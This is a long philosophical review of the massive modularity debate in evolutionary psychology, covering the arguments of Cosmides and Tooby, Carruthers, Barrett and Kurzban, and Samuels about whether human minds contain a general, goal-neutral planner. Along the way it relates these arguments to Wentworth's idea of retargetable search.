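Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, call a problem adaptive if it recurred over evolutionary time and solving it promoted reproduction, however indirectly. Finding food, choosing a mate, avoiding predators and bringing up children all qualify. Natural selection can respond only to situations that have arisen, so Cosmides and Tooby see no reason to expect a mechanism built for problems in general. People's present ability to fly aircraft, for example, cannot explain why their brains took the form they did.

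One of Cosmides and Tooby's examples is the vervet monkey, which has to escape from leopards, eagles and snakes. A vervet should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes if there is an eagle, and stand on its hind legs and search the grass if there is a snake. Vervets have a different alarm call for each predator. If they had a single all-purpose call, the listeners would not know what to do. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that when two problems need different solutions, two specialised mechanisms will outperform one general one, just as the body has a heart to pump blood and a separate liver to deal with poisons.

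Vervets need three responses, but a single mechanism could produce them all by registering which predator is near and selecting the matching response. In *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules* (2004), Woodward and Cowie objected that evolutionary psychologists too readily assume one mechanism for each function. Biological structures often have several functions, as with feathers, which first evolved for warmth and later also served for flight and display. A single function also often depends on several structures. Judging depth by eye, for example, relies on several partly separate mechanisms.

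Cosmides and Tooby have a better argument about learning. Anything that learns by trial and error needs some way to tell an error from a success, and they argue that no single standard works in every area of life. Suppose an ancestral hunter-gatherer with only a general learning mechanism has somehow worked out that sex is necessary for having children. Having sex at every opportunity would be a mistake, because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit diseases. If the learner discovered this too and avoided relatives altogether, that would also be a mistake, since relatives share genes and helping them tends to spread those genes. So a woman would be making an error if she had sex with her brother, and also if she refused to help him. Choosing food requires yet another standard, and a woman who used it to choose a partner would choose badly.

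They add that one lifetime is too short to learn some of these standards. The harmful effects of incest appear as a statistical pattern across many families and generations, and a single person sees only a few cases. Their remaining reason is more computational than evolutionary: a truly general system would have far too many possibilities to work through.

If these arguments work, they rule out a mind with *only* general mechanisms, which is how Cosmides and Tooby state their conclusion. Fodor never proposed such a mind. The arguments still allow a mind with many inborn likes and aversions and one general mechanism for learning how to satisfy them. Woodward and Cowie agree that learning needs constraints that experience does not supply, but deny that these must be modules equipped with knowledge of a subject. For example, infants tend to look at anything roughly face-like, and their brains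 reward them for doing so. These two simple biases may be enough for a more general learning process to build circuits that behave like a face-recognition module.

Food choice provides some direct evidence of specialisation. Barrett and Kurzban discuss an experiment in which people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces, although they knew it was fudge. Barrett and Kurzban infer that the mechanism behind disgust responds to how the food looks and cannot use the knowledge that it is harmless. Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich had objected that people would eat it for a fairly small payment. Barrett and Kurzban answer that people don't normally need to be paid to eat fudge, so the disgust must still be there.

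They are right about that. But someone who eats the fudge for five pounds has weighed disgust against money, and a mechanism that deals only with food cannot do this. Human ancestors faced a similar choice whenever a lion was near a fruit tree. Cosmides and Tooby include the allocation of effort between activities in their list of evolved abilities, so they can call this one more specialised job. However, whatever does this job has to compare motives as different as hunger and fear, so it must deal with everything that motivates the person.

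How far selection favours specialised mechanisms also depends on how stable the environment is, since a mechanism tuned to one set of conditions does well while they last. Woodward and Cowie cite evidence that the climate and social life of early humans were both highly unstable, which would have favoured quick learning and flexible behaviour. It is hard to settle from first principles whether the benefits of flexibility outweighed its drawbacks, such as slower decisions. Specialised problems also do not obviously require specialised devices. The philosopher Richard Samuels has suggested that a few general devices might do as well with a library of specialised programs.

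### Carruthers's arguments from design and from animals

Cosmides and Tooby argue from the problems that human ancestors faced, whereas Carruthers argues from the way evolution builds anything complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument from design in four steps:

1. Evolution constructs biological systems bit by bit.
2. A complex system constructed in this way has to consist of components that work fairly independently and can change separately.
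3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind probably consists of such components throughout.

The second step adapts an idea of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, as Villena explains in *Massive Modularity* (2023). In 1962 Simon imagined two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts each and are often interrupted by telephone calls. One assembles each watch in a single run, so an unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. The other makes stable units of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and so on, so each interruption undoes very little work. Evolution similarly has to keep what already works while something else changes. If every change in how people judged distance also altered how they chose food, most improvements to one would damage the other.

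Woodward and Cowie deny that traits can always change separately. Skin colour can evolve while the rest of the body stays much the same, but the number of lungs cannot, because the genes and developmental processes that give people two lungs also give the body its matching left and right sides. Woodward and Cowie suspect that many mental abilities are more like the number of lungs. Biologists comparing mammal species find that the parts of the brain enlarge together, each at its own steady rate as the whole brain gets larger. This suggests that selection may be unable to enlarge the area responsible for one ability without enlarging other areas too.

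The brain evidence is about size, though, and an area's wiring can change without its size changing, so selection might have changed one ability separately. Carruthers still needs evidence about particular mental traits, because no general rule of biology guarantees that each can change alone.

Even a sound argument from design would not rule out a general reasoner. The heart is a distinct organ with its own function, yet it supplies blood to every other organ. Likewise, a planner that served every goal could be one component among many, and selection could improve it without disturbing vision or memory.

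Carruthers also thinks that a module's inner workings are inaccessible to other mechanisms, since any mechanism with access to them would have to change whenever the module did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this doubtful, because a monitoring mechanism might work the same way regardless of the details of the process it monitored.

Carruthers never states his argument from animals explicitly in *The Architecture of the Mind*, but Wilson reconstructed it in 2008. The argument is that animal minds are massively modular and human minds are incremental extensions of animal minds, so human minds are probably massively modular too. Carruthers's evidence for the first step includes research suggesting that animals learn different things in different ways. A desert ant, for instance, keeps track of its direction and distance from the nest as it wanders, and then runs straight home.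 That calculation would not help an animal learn which foods cause sickness.

Wilson objects that evidence like this shows domain specificity, which is not central to what Carruthers means by a module. He also points out that many small steps can together destroy something that each step alone preserves. Suppose an animal has twenty mechanisms that exchange no information, and each small step in its evolution opens a channel between two of them. No single step makes the mind much less modular, but after 190 steps every mechanism is connected to every other.

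Wilson doesn't show that human evolution went this way, but he doesn't need to, because Carruthers has to assume that it didn't. The argument from animals makes it likely that people still have many of their ancestors' specialised mechanisms, but it gives much less reason to think that nothing more general has been added since.

### Instinct blindness

Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, call people's unawareness of their own mental mechanisms "instinct blindness". The mechanisms that let people see, speak, find somebody beautiful or return a favour work so well that nobody notices them. Psychologists therefore spend more time studying mathematics and chess, which people are bad at, than the things people do well.

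Introspection would miss specialised mechanisms if they ran smoothly, but our failure to notice them is not evidence that they exist. We would notice none whether we had a hundred smoothly running mechanisms or none at all. A general reasoner could also escape notice if it ran smoothly enough.

Cosmides and Tooby recommend looking for such mechanisms by analysing the job each one has to do, and they borrow an example from the vision scientist David Marr. Someone who took a cash register apart could discover how it adds, but would have to know about shopping to understand why it adds prices instead of multiplying them. The order in which goods reach the till should not affect the bill, and buying something and then returning it should cost nothing. Addition meets these requirements. Similarly, psychologists who know what problem a mental mechanism evolved to solve can make an informed guess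 about how it works and design an experiment to test the guess.

It is harder to find out what an ancestral mind had to do than what a till has to do. Woodward and Cowie compare the task to reconstructing the life of a fossil bird whose head is missing. Without the skull, nobody could tell that the bird had a reinforced beak like a woodpecker's, so nobody would guess that it had to get at insects under bark. Villena proposes treating massive modularity as a discovery heuristic, a way of coming up with hypotheses, rather than as an established fact about the mind. This seems the right use for arguments from ancestral problems, which can suggest experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought of but can't replace them.

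### What functional specialisation costs

Barrett and Kurzban avoid many objections by requiring only that a module be functionally specialised. They agree with the psychologist Steven Pinker that a mechanism is defined by the operation it performs on information, not by a list of features like Fodor's. They point out that skin, eyes and livers share no such list, although each is a distinct part of the body with its own function.

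Barrett and Kurzban still call every module domain specific, but by "domain" they mean the form of input that a mechanism can process, whatever the input is about. The rule of logic that leads from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" to "the match is off" works equally well for matches, taxes and quarks, so most people would call it general. Barrett and Kurzban call it domain specific because it needs a statement of the form "if this, then that". They take a similar view of working memory, which briefly holds information on any subject, because each of its components requires information in a particular format. They conclude that no natural line separates domain-specific mechanisms from domain-general ones.

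A module in this sense can also use a great deal of information. Pinker's example is an internet search engine, a specialised device with access to the whole internet. A module can process inputs it did not evolve for, too. Sperber distinguishes a module's proper domain, the inputs that natural selection shaped it to process, from its actual domain, which includes any other inputs it can process. For example, Barrett and Kurzban suggest that drivers may rely on mechanisms that evolved for avoiding collisions on foot.

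A general planner would meet this definition too. Its job is to plan, and natural selection may well have shaped it for that job. It accepts only inputs of a certain form: a goal and a description of the situation. Villena distinguishes between being specific to a task and to a subject matter, and the planner is specific only to a task. So if Benito, the LessWrong organiser, uses a single planner both to find beds for guests and to ship books abroad, Barrett and Kurzban can count it as a module and still call his mind massively modular.

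They might well accept this, since they think it is more useful to ask what computational properties a system has than whether it is a module. That is sensible advice, but anyone who follows it can no longer use massive modularity as a reason to doubt that people have a general reasoner. Woodward and Cowie complain that evolutionary psychologists often find evidence of a module in a thin sense, for example that people reason differently about cheating, and then assume that the module is also encapsulated, innate and separately evolved.

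### Two levels of description

Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that the dispute over definitions comes from confusing levels of description. At the intentional level, a person has beliefs and desires and decides what to do. At the functional level, there are only mechanisms that take inputs and return outputs. At the implementational level, there are nerve cells and other physical parts. Descriptions at all three levels can be true at once. For example, vanilla ice cream has a taste and also contains molecules of vanillin, and it would be a mistake to fault a drawing of the molecule for leaving out the taste.

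Pietraszewski and Wertz read Fodor as describing the mind at the intentional level, the level of beliefs and desires, while evolutionary psychologists describe it at the functional level. They argue that his notion of encapsulation makes sense only if something else in the mind can use everything the organism knows, and they think the only candidate is a central agent, the "I" that consults its memory and makes up its mind. In their view, this agent exists at the intentional level, and at the functional level there are only the mechanisms that produce it, each of which takes only certain inputs. They call massive modularity at this level "boringly axiomatic", because natural selection can produce only evolved functions, their by-products and random noise.

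Encapsulation does make sense without a central agent, however, as a fact about which mechanisms can use which information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, measuring the lines affects what the viewer says about them but not how they look, and one can state that difference without mentioning an "I". Pietraszewski and Wertz accept that Fodor could have meant something like this, but hold that he did not. The absence of a central agent at the functional level also does not rule out a mechanism that plans for any goal. Such a mechanism would only have to fetch the information relevant to each goal, and would not need access to everything at once.

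Egeland replies that they have misdescribed both sides. Many critics of massive modularity do not define modules by encapsulation, and many of its defenders mean more than functional specialisation. Both groups often have domain specificity in mind, in the ordinary sense of a restricted subject matter. Cosmides and Tooby, for example, have proposed modules for recognising faces, using tools and caring for children. Whether the mind also contains mechanisms that work on a broad range of subjects is a question about the functional level, and people can disagree about it without misunderstanding each other.

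Egeland also denies that Darwin's theory settles this question. To show what a real consequence of the theory looks like, he starts from a simplified version of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is an organism's value for the trait, w is its fitness, which can be thought of as its number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. Suppose half of a population has some trait (z = 1) and leaves three offspring each, while the other half lacks it (z = 0) and leaves one each. The covariance between fitness and the trait is 0.5 and average fitness is 2, so the trait's average value rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75, which means three quarters of the next generation will have the trait.

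Once biologists know how a trait affects reproduction, they can use the equation to work out whether it will spread. The calculation is the same whether the trait is a mechanism for spotting snakes or one for planning in general, so they cannot use it to work out which mental mechanisms people have.

Egeland therefore wants each side to make predictions that researchers can test. One prediction is that if a general ability contributes to all mental tests, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. They do, and psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. It counts against a set of completely independent abilities, but it doesn't establish a single general mechanism, because specialised mechanisms may share parts. Pietraszewski and Wertz compare such mechanisms to making a chair and making a canoe, which are different jobs that use some of the same tools. Blunt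 saws would make both the chairs and the canoes worse, and a poorly working shared part could likewise lower scores on several tests.

### What this means for retargetable search

The evolutionary case counts most against the claim that one mechanism does all the planning, because a single planner for every kind of goal would be surprising if selection usually builds specialists. But Cosmides and Tooby's argument about standards of success does not apply to a retargetable planner like the one Wentworth describes. Their general learner fails because it has no way to tell success from failure across the whole of life. A retargetable planner receives its standard of success from outside, as part of the goal. Hunger could supply the goal of finding food, affection for a sister could supply the goal of helping her, and the same planner could work on both. People may therefore need many specialised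 motives and still have only one planner, provided that it could work in a reasonable time.

Pietraszewski and Wertz would question whether there is a fact about how many mechanisms do the planning. They point out that the digestive system is one mechanism, but so are the small intestine and each of the tiny projections that line it. Likewise, one researcher might describe a single planner where another describes a dozen parts that plan together. The claim that there is one mechanism needs a more definite meaning, for instance that the same parts do the planning whether the goal concerns food, friends or railways.

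The evolutionary case gives little reason to doubt that people can handle many subjects and goals. Specialised motives may limit which goals people adopt and keep, but they do not limit which goals a planner could work on once given them.

Cosmides and Tooby's view has clearer consequences for goal-neutrality. They expect a mechanism to perform well only in conditions that resemble those in which it evolved. If that holds for planning, people should plan better for a goal such as winning allies than for a goal with no ancestral counterpart, even when they know just as much about each. A goal-neutral planner would then plan equally well for both.

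The evolutionary arguments do not settle whether people search for plans or retrieve them. A specialised mechanism might store a response for each kind of situation, as the vervets' alarm system seems to. But Barrett and Kurzban give the example of the immune system, a specialised system that combines parts in new ways and so can fight germs that no human ancestor ever met.

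## How a modular mind could plan and think flexibly

The parts of an immune system can combine in new ways because they meet in the same blood. A mind made of specialised mechanisms would also need a way to bring its parts together, and critics doubt that it could do this without a general reasoner. The mind would have to send each problem to a module that can handle it. When a problem spans several subjects, as finding the thirteen beds did, it would also have to combine the information from each.

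### Getting a problem to the right module

Barrett and Kurzban describe Fodor's argument that however many specialised modules a mind has, it also needs some device broad enough to accept all their inputs and route them. Suppose a mind has one module for triangles and another for squares. Whatever sends each shape to the right module has to accept both, so it is less specialised than either. If two narrower devices share the sorting, something else must sort the shapes between them, and so on.

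The anthropologist Clark Barrett (2005) answers Fodor's argument in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*. Fodor's argument depends on the assumption that information travels along fixed channels, so something has to direct it at every junction. Barrett instead compares modules to enzymes, the molecules that speed up chemical reactions in cells. Many kinds of enzyme share the same fluid with many other molecules, and nothing delivers the right molecule to the right enzyme. Each enzyme binds only to molecules that fit the shape of its binding site. It alters the molecule and releases it, and a different enzyme may then act on the result. Modules could similarly share a common pool of information, with each one responding only to items in a form that fits it and returning its results to the pool. Eyes and ears already work without a sorter, since light and sound reach both but each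 organ responds to only one of them.

The pool in Barrett's model holds information on every subject, and every module can access it. This general access is close to the openness that Fodor claimed for central systems. But the pool is not a general reasoner, because it doesn't draw conclusions or compare plans.

Barrett's enzyme model works best when an item's form shows which module should deal with it, as three corners do for a triangle. Cheating has no such obvious mark. If a colleague takes the last of the office coffee, whether he is cheating depends on his having paid into the coffee fund, and something has to establish that before a cheat-detecting module can respond. The model allows for intermediate steps, just as enzymes can attach tags to a molecule that change how other enzymes treat it. One mechanism might tag the coffee as shared and another might tag the colleague as not having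 paid, and the two tags together might fit the cheat-detecting module.

Hung (2014) argues in *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* that the model escapes Fodor's regress only with serious drawbacks, and that it is sensitive to the form of information but not to its meaning. Barrett and Kurzban hold that no part of the brain responds to meaning directly, since nerve cells can react only to form. They are right, so the objection applies only where an item's form is a poor guide to its meaning. The coffee may be such a case, if the necessary tags depend on facts from many parts of life.

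Huang (2014), in *The Nativist Input Problem*, accepts that Barrett has dealt with the regress but raises another difficulty. Recognising what kind of situation one is in usually takes judgement. If evolutionary psychologists are right, this judgement must come from rules of thumb that evolved for ancestral situations and are reliable only in similar ones. Huang's example is an expedition to Antarctica, for which evolution could not have prepared anybody. Nothing ensures that the old rules would send the problems of polar travel to the right modules in the right order. Learning might correct the rules, but Huang argues that evolutionary psychologists can accept only learning that is tightly constrained by inborn knowledge, and such learning would stay close to the ancestral cases.

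This is a strong argument against a mind whose routing is entirely inborn. A mind could do better by trial and error, giving a problem to one module and trying another if the first failed. That would require learning that isn't tied to any subject. Huang's opponents may not want to accept this, but a mechanism that learns where to send problems is still not a planner. Collins (2004), in *On the input problem for massive modularity*, concludes that Fodor has not refuted massive modularity in principle, and that the practical problem of routing is "a problem for everyone". This seems right, because a general reasoner in Antarctica would also have to work out which of its facts and methods applied there.

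Sperber proposes that modules compete for limited resources, which would allow flexible thinking without a controller. Someone who wakes and sees a wet street would normally infer that it has rained. But cleaners wash this street on the first of every month. If the person has both the date and the wet street in mind, the belief about cleaning becomes more salient. The module that uses this belief is then more likely to get the resources it needs, and the inference to rain does not go ahead. Each module still follows its own simple rule, but the mind adapts because context affects which modules run. Sperber thinks that relevance, roughly how much a thought yields for the effort it takes, might allocate resources better than salience does. He admits that this is only "a vague line of investigation". The example depends on the date coming to mind, and he does not explain in detail why useful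 beliefs should come to mind often enough.

### A simple planning module

Inferring rain takes a single step, whereas a plan needs a series of steps that lead to something the planner wants. Carruthers, in *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, describes a very simple module that could find such a series, and suggests that some animals may have one. It works as follows:

1. Take the strongest current desire, P.
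2. Search memory for a belief of the form "if Q, then P", or prompt the belief-forming modules to produce one.
3. Check whether Q is an action the animal knows how to perform, and whether present circumstances allow it.
4. If they do, perform Q.
5. If they do not, search for a belief of the form "if R, then Q", and check R in the same way. If Q is about to happen anyway, just wait.
6. If this takes more than *n* "if" beliefs, stop and turn to the next strongest desire.

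Suppose a chimpanzee has this module, *n* is 3, and its strongest desire is to have a drink. The module finds the belief "if I put my mouth to the stream, I will have a drink". The chimpanzee knows how to do this, but the stream is out of reach. The module therefore searches for a way to reach it and finds "if I go down the bank, I can put my mouth to the stream". The bank is right in front of the chimpanzee, so it goes down.

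Now suppose the chimpanzee is more hungry than thirsty and wants to eat a nut. The module finds "if I hit the nut with a stone, I can eat it". There is a nut but no stone. The next search finds "if I go to the fig tree, I will have a stone to hit the nut with", and the fig tree is in sight, so the chimpanzee walks to it. The module has returned a different plan because the desire changed, while the animal, its surroundings and the procedure stayed the same. If *n* were 1, the module would have abandoned both plans after the first belief.

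Almost any belief could be a step towards something the animal wants, so the module is input-unrestricted. But it can only link "if" beliefs into a chain, prompt other systems for more of them, and act. Carruthers supposes that it cannot even join two beliefs with "and". The chimpanzee might believe that there are stones by the fig tree and that there are nuts there, yet be unable to conclude that the tree has both. With a small addition, the module could store a decision such as "I'll do Q" with the circumstances that Q requires, and act when they arise.

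Carruthers counts this as a module because it has its own function and, while it works, consults only a small store of its own, such as a list of actions the animal can perform. He treats the beliefs it fetches from memory as inputs rather than as part of that store, so the module's encapsulation depends partly on how one classifies information. Barrett and Kurzban observe that the line between a mechanism's inputs and outside influences on it is clear only if information enters at one end and leaves at the other, as in a pipe. Carruthers's module, however, retrieves more information partway through its work. It cannot do much with that information, and this limit remains however one classifies the beliefs.

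So a leading defender of massive modularity proposes a single mechanism that plans for whichever desire is strongest. The mechanism also resembles the search Wentworth describes, because when an action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a smaller problem for the same procedure, as reaching Sacramento did on the way to Seattle. It is less capable than A* because it acts on the first workable chain of actions and never compares two ways of reaching the water.

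In *Distinctively human thinking*, Carruthers assumes that all mammals have a simple practical reasoning system of this kind, which he calls "non-domain-specific". His evidence that such systems are very old includes the desert ant, which uses the direction it has calculated either to carry food home or to return to a place where it found food earlier. Both goals concern foraging, though, so the ant is weak evidence for a planner that would accept any kind of goal.

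### What human planning adds

Carruthers writes that human planning "isn't at all like this". Someone looking for beds for guests might reason that either the hotel or the neighbour's flat will do, but that the flat will not do if the two guests who have quarrelled are both coming. This reasoning requires "or", "not" and "and", and it combines facts about buildings with facts about feelings.

Carruthers's evidence that people can combine subjects freely is partly introspective. In *On Fodor's Problem*, he writes that he can think about thoughts, then horses, then a landslide, and then wonder what led him from one to the next, which brings all three into a single thought. He calls this ability "manifest to ordinary introspection". He trusts introspection much less as a guide to how thinking works. When people judge that an action would be best and then do it, he says, they are usually unaware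 of any separate desire to do what is best, though such a desire may still influence them.

The two observations are compatible, because the first is about what people can think and the second is about the mechanism. The first doesn't really depend on introspection. People can say a sentence about thoughts, horses and falling stones, and others can test whether they understand it by asking them what follows from it. It would be harder to use this test to confirm Carruthers's broader impression that there are "no specific limits" on the kinds of reasoning people use when deciding what to do.

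Carruthers starts his account of human planning with mental rehearsal, which he thinks is older than language. Once the planner has found a possible action, it sends the supposition "I do this" back to the other modules as if it were new information. They work out what else would happen, which may make the plan look better or worse. One piece of evidence comes from chimpanzees. A low-ranking chimpanzee that knows where food is hidden, and has learned that a dominant one will follow and take it, walks the other way and starts digging. When the dominant animal takes over the digging, the first doubles back and eats the food. Carruthers thinks the chimpanzee must have imagined what would happen, even if it has no idea what the other believes. But it might have dug in the wrong place once by chance, got the food as a result, and repeated the trick.

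Stone tools are better evidence of planning. Humans 400,000 years ago planned several blows ahead, even though each stone broke a little differently. Carruthers cites studies that reconstructed the order in which the flakes came off, and modern toolmakers' experience that the work cannot become routine. Some of the tools also have fine three-dimensional symmetry, which suggests that their makers imagined how the stone would look from the other side. This evidence shows fairly sophisticated planning, but only in stoneworking.

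Rehearsal is useful only if its results affect what the planner wants. Carruthers proposes that many desire-producing modules react to each imagined outcome, that the body responds to these reactions, and that a simple mechanism adds up the bodily responses. Suppose the thirsty chimpanzee's desire to drink has a strength of 8 on an invented scale. After rehearsing the trip, the chimpanzee expects a rival at the stream, which counts for −5, and shade, which counts for +1. The total falls to 4, so a desire for nuts with a strength of 6 takes over.

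Carruthers supports this with the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with damage to the front of the brain could usually judge sensibly what they ought to do but then failed to do it. Damasio thinks they had lost the ability to monitor their own bodily reactions. The patients are good evidence that someone can judge an action best without being moved to do it, but weaker evidence for Damasio's explanation, since frontal damage might disrupt action in other ways.

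None of this yet combines different subjects in a single thought. Carruthers proposes that language does this. The language module receives the outputs of the other modules so that people can report them, and grammar allows it to merge sentences. For example, it can combine "The toy is by the long wall" and "The toy is by the blue wall" into "The toy is by the long blue wall." If the person says this in inner speech, the mechanisms for understanding speech process it almost as if someone else had said it and pass its content back to the modules. The modules then draw further conclusions, which can enter new sentences. Experiments are needed to test whether people need language to combine information in this way.

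In *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought*, Carruthers limits the claim to one place in the mind, the step between the modules that form beliefs and desires and the system that plans. Vision combines shape and position without language, and an animal could store everything it knows about a companion in one mental folder. He thinks it could not draw conclusions from several kinds of information in the folder together, except in planning. He adds that early humans could have planned well without joining contents at all, because each link in a chain of "if" beliefs can come from a different module. For part of the grocery trip in Wentworth's argument, one module might supply "if I leave at five, I will pass the shop", and another "if I pass the shop, I can buy peas".

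Merging sentences only rearranges what the modules have already produced, so new ideas need another source. Carruthers adds a supposition generator, or "supposer", which makes up sentences by following similarities, analogies and past associations. For example, a child sees that a banana is shaped a bit like a telephone and supposes that it is one. She knows that people can call her grandmother by telephone, so she pretends to ring her. Carruthers believes that pretend play evolved because it trains children to make useful suppositions as adults.

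Some suppositions then have to become beliefs. Carruthers thinks people judge their own silent sentences with the habits they already use to judge what others tell them, checking for conflict with what they know and preferring what is simple and informative. He calls the result a "virtual" faculty of inference because no separate module performs the inference.

A specialised mechanism might also reach every subject if it dealt with thoughts and statements. Sperber's *Metarepresentations in an Evolutionary Perspective* is about this ability to represent representations, as in "Bill thought that the house was on fire". The sentence is about Bill's thought, but understanding it also requires representing a house and a fire. A module for thoughts therefore has access to all other subjects through its own narrow one. Sperber and Hugo Mercier argued in 2018 that reason itself is a module of this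 type, one among many, which produces intuitions about reasons. It could help people assess an argument for a plan, which is different from finding the plan.

Carruthers's additions show that a mind without a general reasoner could have thoughts about anything and try out new ideas. Huang objects that this does not show the resulting plans would be any good. Modules that interact in cycles will certainly produce something, but the account does not explain why the result should be a workable plan for crossing Antarctica. Huang notes that Carruthers wrote only that "there is some reason to hope" that the puzzle of flexibility can be solved.

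### Whether the planner is goal-neutral

In Carruthers's account, the modules that produce desires mostly influence which goals the planner receives. Although many of them evaluate every plan, the planner need not favour the goals they evolved to serve. In the simple procedure, P is a blank that any desire can fill. Reactions to a plan's side effects depend on the plan, not on its goal. A chimpanzee that went to the stream to fetch a stone would meet the same rival as one that went to drink, and the same −5 would apply. Any planner for an animal with several interests would have to take such drawbacks into account.

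The bias comes in earlier, because the planner works on the strongest desire and the modules determine how strong each desire is. Nobody has a module that responds to large iron cubes, so the goal of building one would start with a strength of zero and never reach the planner. A goal that the modules respond to negatively could reach the planner and then fade, as rehearsal kept bringing up its unpleasant side. This fits the LessWrong commenter's view that old drives and habits would eventually regain their influence.

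Carruthers proposes a way for unusual goals to get past this filter. People often turn a desire into a statement, such as "getting P would be good", and can then reason about it like any other claim. Someone could conclude that building an iron cube would be best, perhaps because an employer will pay for it or because a bridge needs a counterweight. Judging something good is different from wanting it, so Carruthers suggests that people have an innate desire to do whatever they judge best. Alternatively, "this would be best" may turn into "this is what I must do", which triggers a module that evolved to make people follow social rules. Either mechanism could motivate people to pursue almost any goal that they can put into words and find reasons for. The mechanism would sometimes fail, and Carruthers uses such failures to explain weakness of will, in which people judge one action best but do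 another.

On this account, the planning step is goal-neutral even though the person as a whole is not. Carruthers designed the planner to be goal-neutral, so his model shows only that a modular mind could contain such a planner, not that human minds do. His claim that people have an innate desire to do what is best is especially speculative. He infers this desire because his theory requires it and because it fits with weakness of will, and he concedes that its evolution is not easy to explain.

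### Whether thought has a workspace for goals

Carruthers later made a stronger claim in *On central cognition* (2014). He argues that conscious thinking and reasoning use working memory, which depends on sensory images such as mental pictures and the sounds of inner speech. He concludes that the central mind has no workspace in which goals, decisions, intentions or non-sensory judgements can be active, and that these states operate unconsciously.

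Carruthers's argument depends on how attention works. Attention has to boost a thought to make it available to many systems at once, and he holds that it does this by acting on brain areas that process sights and sounds. An abstract concept can therefore enter the workspace only as part of an image, as when someone sees an ambiguous drawing as a rabbit.

If this is right, someone who silently says "my goal is to ship the books" has produced a sentence in inner speech, not put a goal into a central planner. That sentence may or may not cause a desire elsewhere in the mind. The simple planning module could still exist, since desires could reach it unconsciously, but nobody could find its goal by examining conscious thought.

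Wu, in *Being in the Workspace, from a Neural Point of View*, accepts for the sake of argument that attention always passes through sensory areas, but denies that Carruthers's conclusion follows. Those areas might only relay the signal to other areas that hold abstract concepts. Brain scans would show activity in sensory areas whether they supplied the material of thought or only passed attention along. Wu also thinks of the workspace as a temporary network rather than a fixed place. A belief could enter it when the nerve cells that carry it join the network and supply information for the task.

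Wu also objects that Carruthers never explains what it means to "bind" a concept into an image. The most natural reading is that the brain activates the concept and the image together and passes both on for further use. On that reading, the concept would have the direct role in thinking that Carruthers denies it.

To decide between the two views, researchers would have to find out which areas hold abstract concepts and what those areas connect to. They would also need to find out whether these areas supply information for reasoning, and whether they can do so without help from sensory areas. Wu considers the question "still quite live". The reply shows that activity in sensory areas is not enough to exclude goals from the workspace, but it does not show that goals enter it.

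Gomez-Lavin (2020), in *Working memory is not a natural kind and cannot explain central cognition*, questions whether there is a single workspace. Psychologists usually say that working memory both holds and manipulates information. Gomez-Lavin argues that areas throughout the cortex hold information, by many different mechanisms, so this function does not identify one system. Gomez-Lavin also argues that manipulating information, as psychologists' tasks measure it, amounts to reasoning and drawing inferences, which working memory was supposed to explain. If this is correct, evidence that people use working memory when they plan would not show that they have a single planner, because the term would cover many different brain processes.

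## A general processor with specialised knowledge

Carruthers tries to explain flexible thought in terms of specialised parts. Other theorists accept that much of the mind is specialised but hold that something general does the reasoning. These theorists disagree with each other about what is specialised and where the general part comes from.

### The library model

Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, proposes a "library model" of the mind. On this model, people have a good deal of specialised knowledge from birth, perhaps about physical objects, numbers and other minds, but they use general mechanisms to reason with it. The knowledge is like the books in a library, and the general processor is like a reader who uses them. Perception and language may still have modules of their own.

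Both kinds of mind can judge that the colleague who takes the last of the office coffee without having paid into the fund has cheated. In a mind made of special processors, a mechanism for social exchange reaches this judgement by comparing what he took with what he paid. In a library mind, the general processor reaches it by applying a stored item, roughly "anyone who takes a benefit without paying for it has cheated", just as it would apply "if it rains, the match is off".

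Both minds catch the colleague, and both could do so quickly and without teaching if natural selection had supplied the mechanism in one and the stored statement in the other. Both would also do worse with a rule about an unfamiliar subject, for which one has no processor and the other no relevant knowledge. So even a striking skill at spotting cheats would fit either design.

Samuels also points out that a general-purpose computer can run specialised programs, such as a word processor or Tetris. A program differs from knowledge because it consists of instructions, which are neither true nor false. He finds it unclear whether evolutionary psychologists take modules to be separate pieces of hardware or only separate programs. If they mean programs, a single processor might run them all, and massive modularity would be compatible with a general-purpose machine.

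The library model gives Samuels an answer to Cosmides and Tooby, who argued that a general learner could not discover what counts as success in each area of life. A general processor that knew the standards from birth would not have to discover them. One of their examples is how much to help relatives. Natural selection favours helping when

C < r × B

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r measures how closely the two are related. Suppose helping costs the equivalent of one child and gives the relative the equivalent of three. For a full sister, r is 1/2, so the right-hand side is 1.5 and helping pays. For a first cousin, r is 1/8, the right-hand side is 0.375, and it does not. Nobody could learn this rule by watching their relatives, but a general processor could have it in the library from the start. Stored knowledge could also reduce the number of possibilities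 that the processor has to consider.

This is a good reply to the inference from specialised problems to specialised processors, but it is not evidence for the library model. Samuels claims only that the evolutionary arguments give no reason to prefer the rival model. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since in a passage Samuels quotes, Cosmides and Tooby ask for mechanisms that have specialised procedures, work on specialised representations, or both.

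### What could tell the two designs apart

Patterns of damage seem the obvious test, and the best-studied case is reasoning about minds. In one task, Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, and Anne moves it. Participants have to say where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds usually get this right. Samuels cites research in which autistic adolescents and adults had considerable difficulty with such tasks, even when their IQs were in the normal range. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, routinely passed, although their IQs were typically in the 50s and 60s.

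This looks like a module for understanding minds that is damaged in one group and intact in the other. Samuels replies that the damage might be to stored knowledge instead, as it might in any dissociation. One objection is that if people with Williams syndrome have a weak general processor, they should reason badly about minds too. Samuels answers that the processor may be strong enough for the task about Sally's marble but too weak for harder problems. The psychologist Helen Tager-Flusberg had found that they failed more advanced tasks about minds. A partly damaged module would also explain that finding, as would an intact module that handles the easy tasks and leaves the hard ones to a weak general processor.

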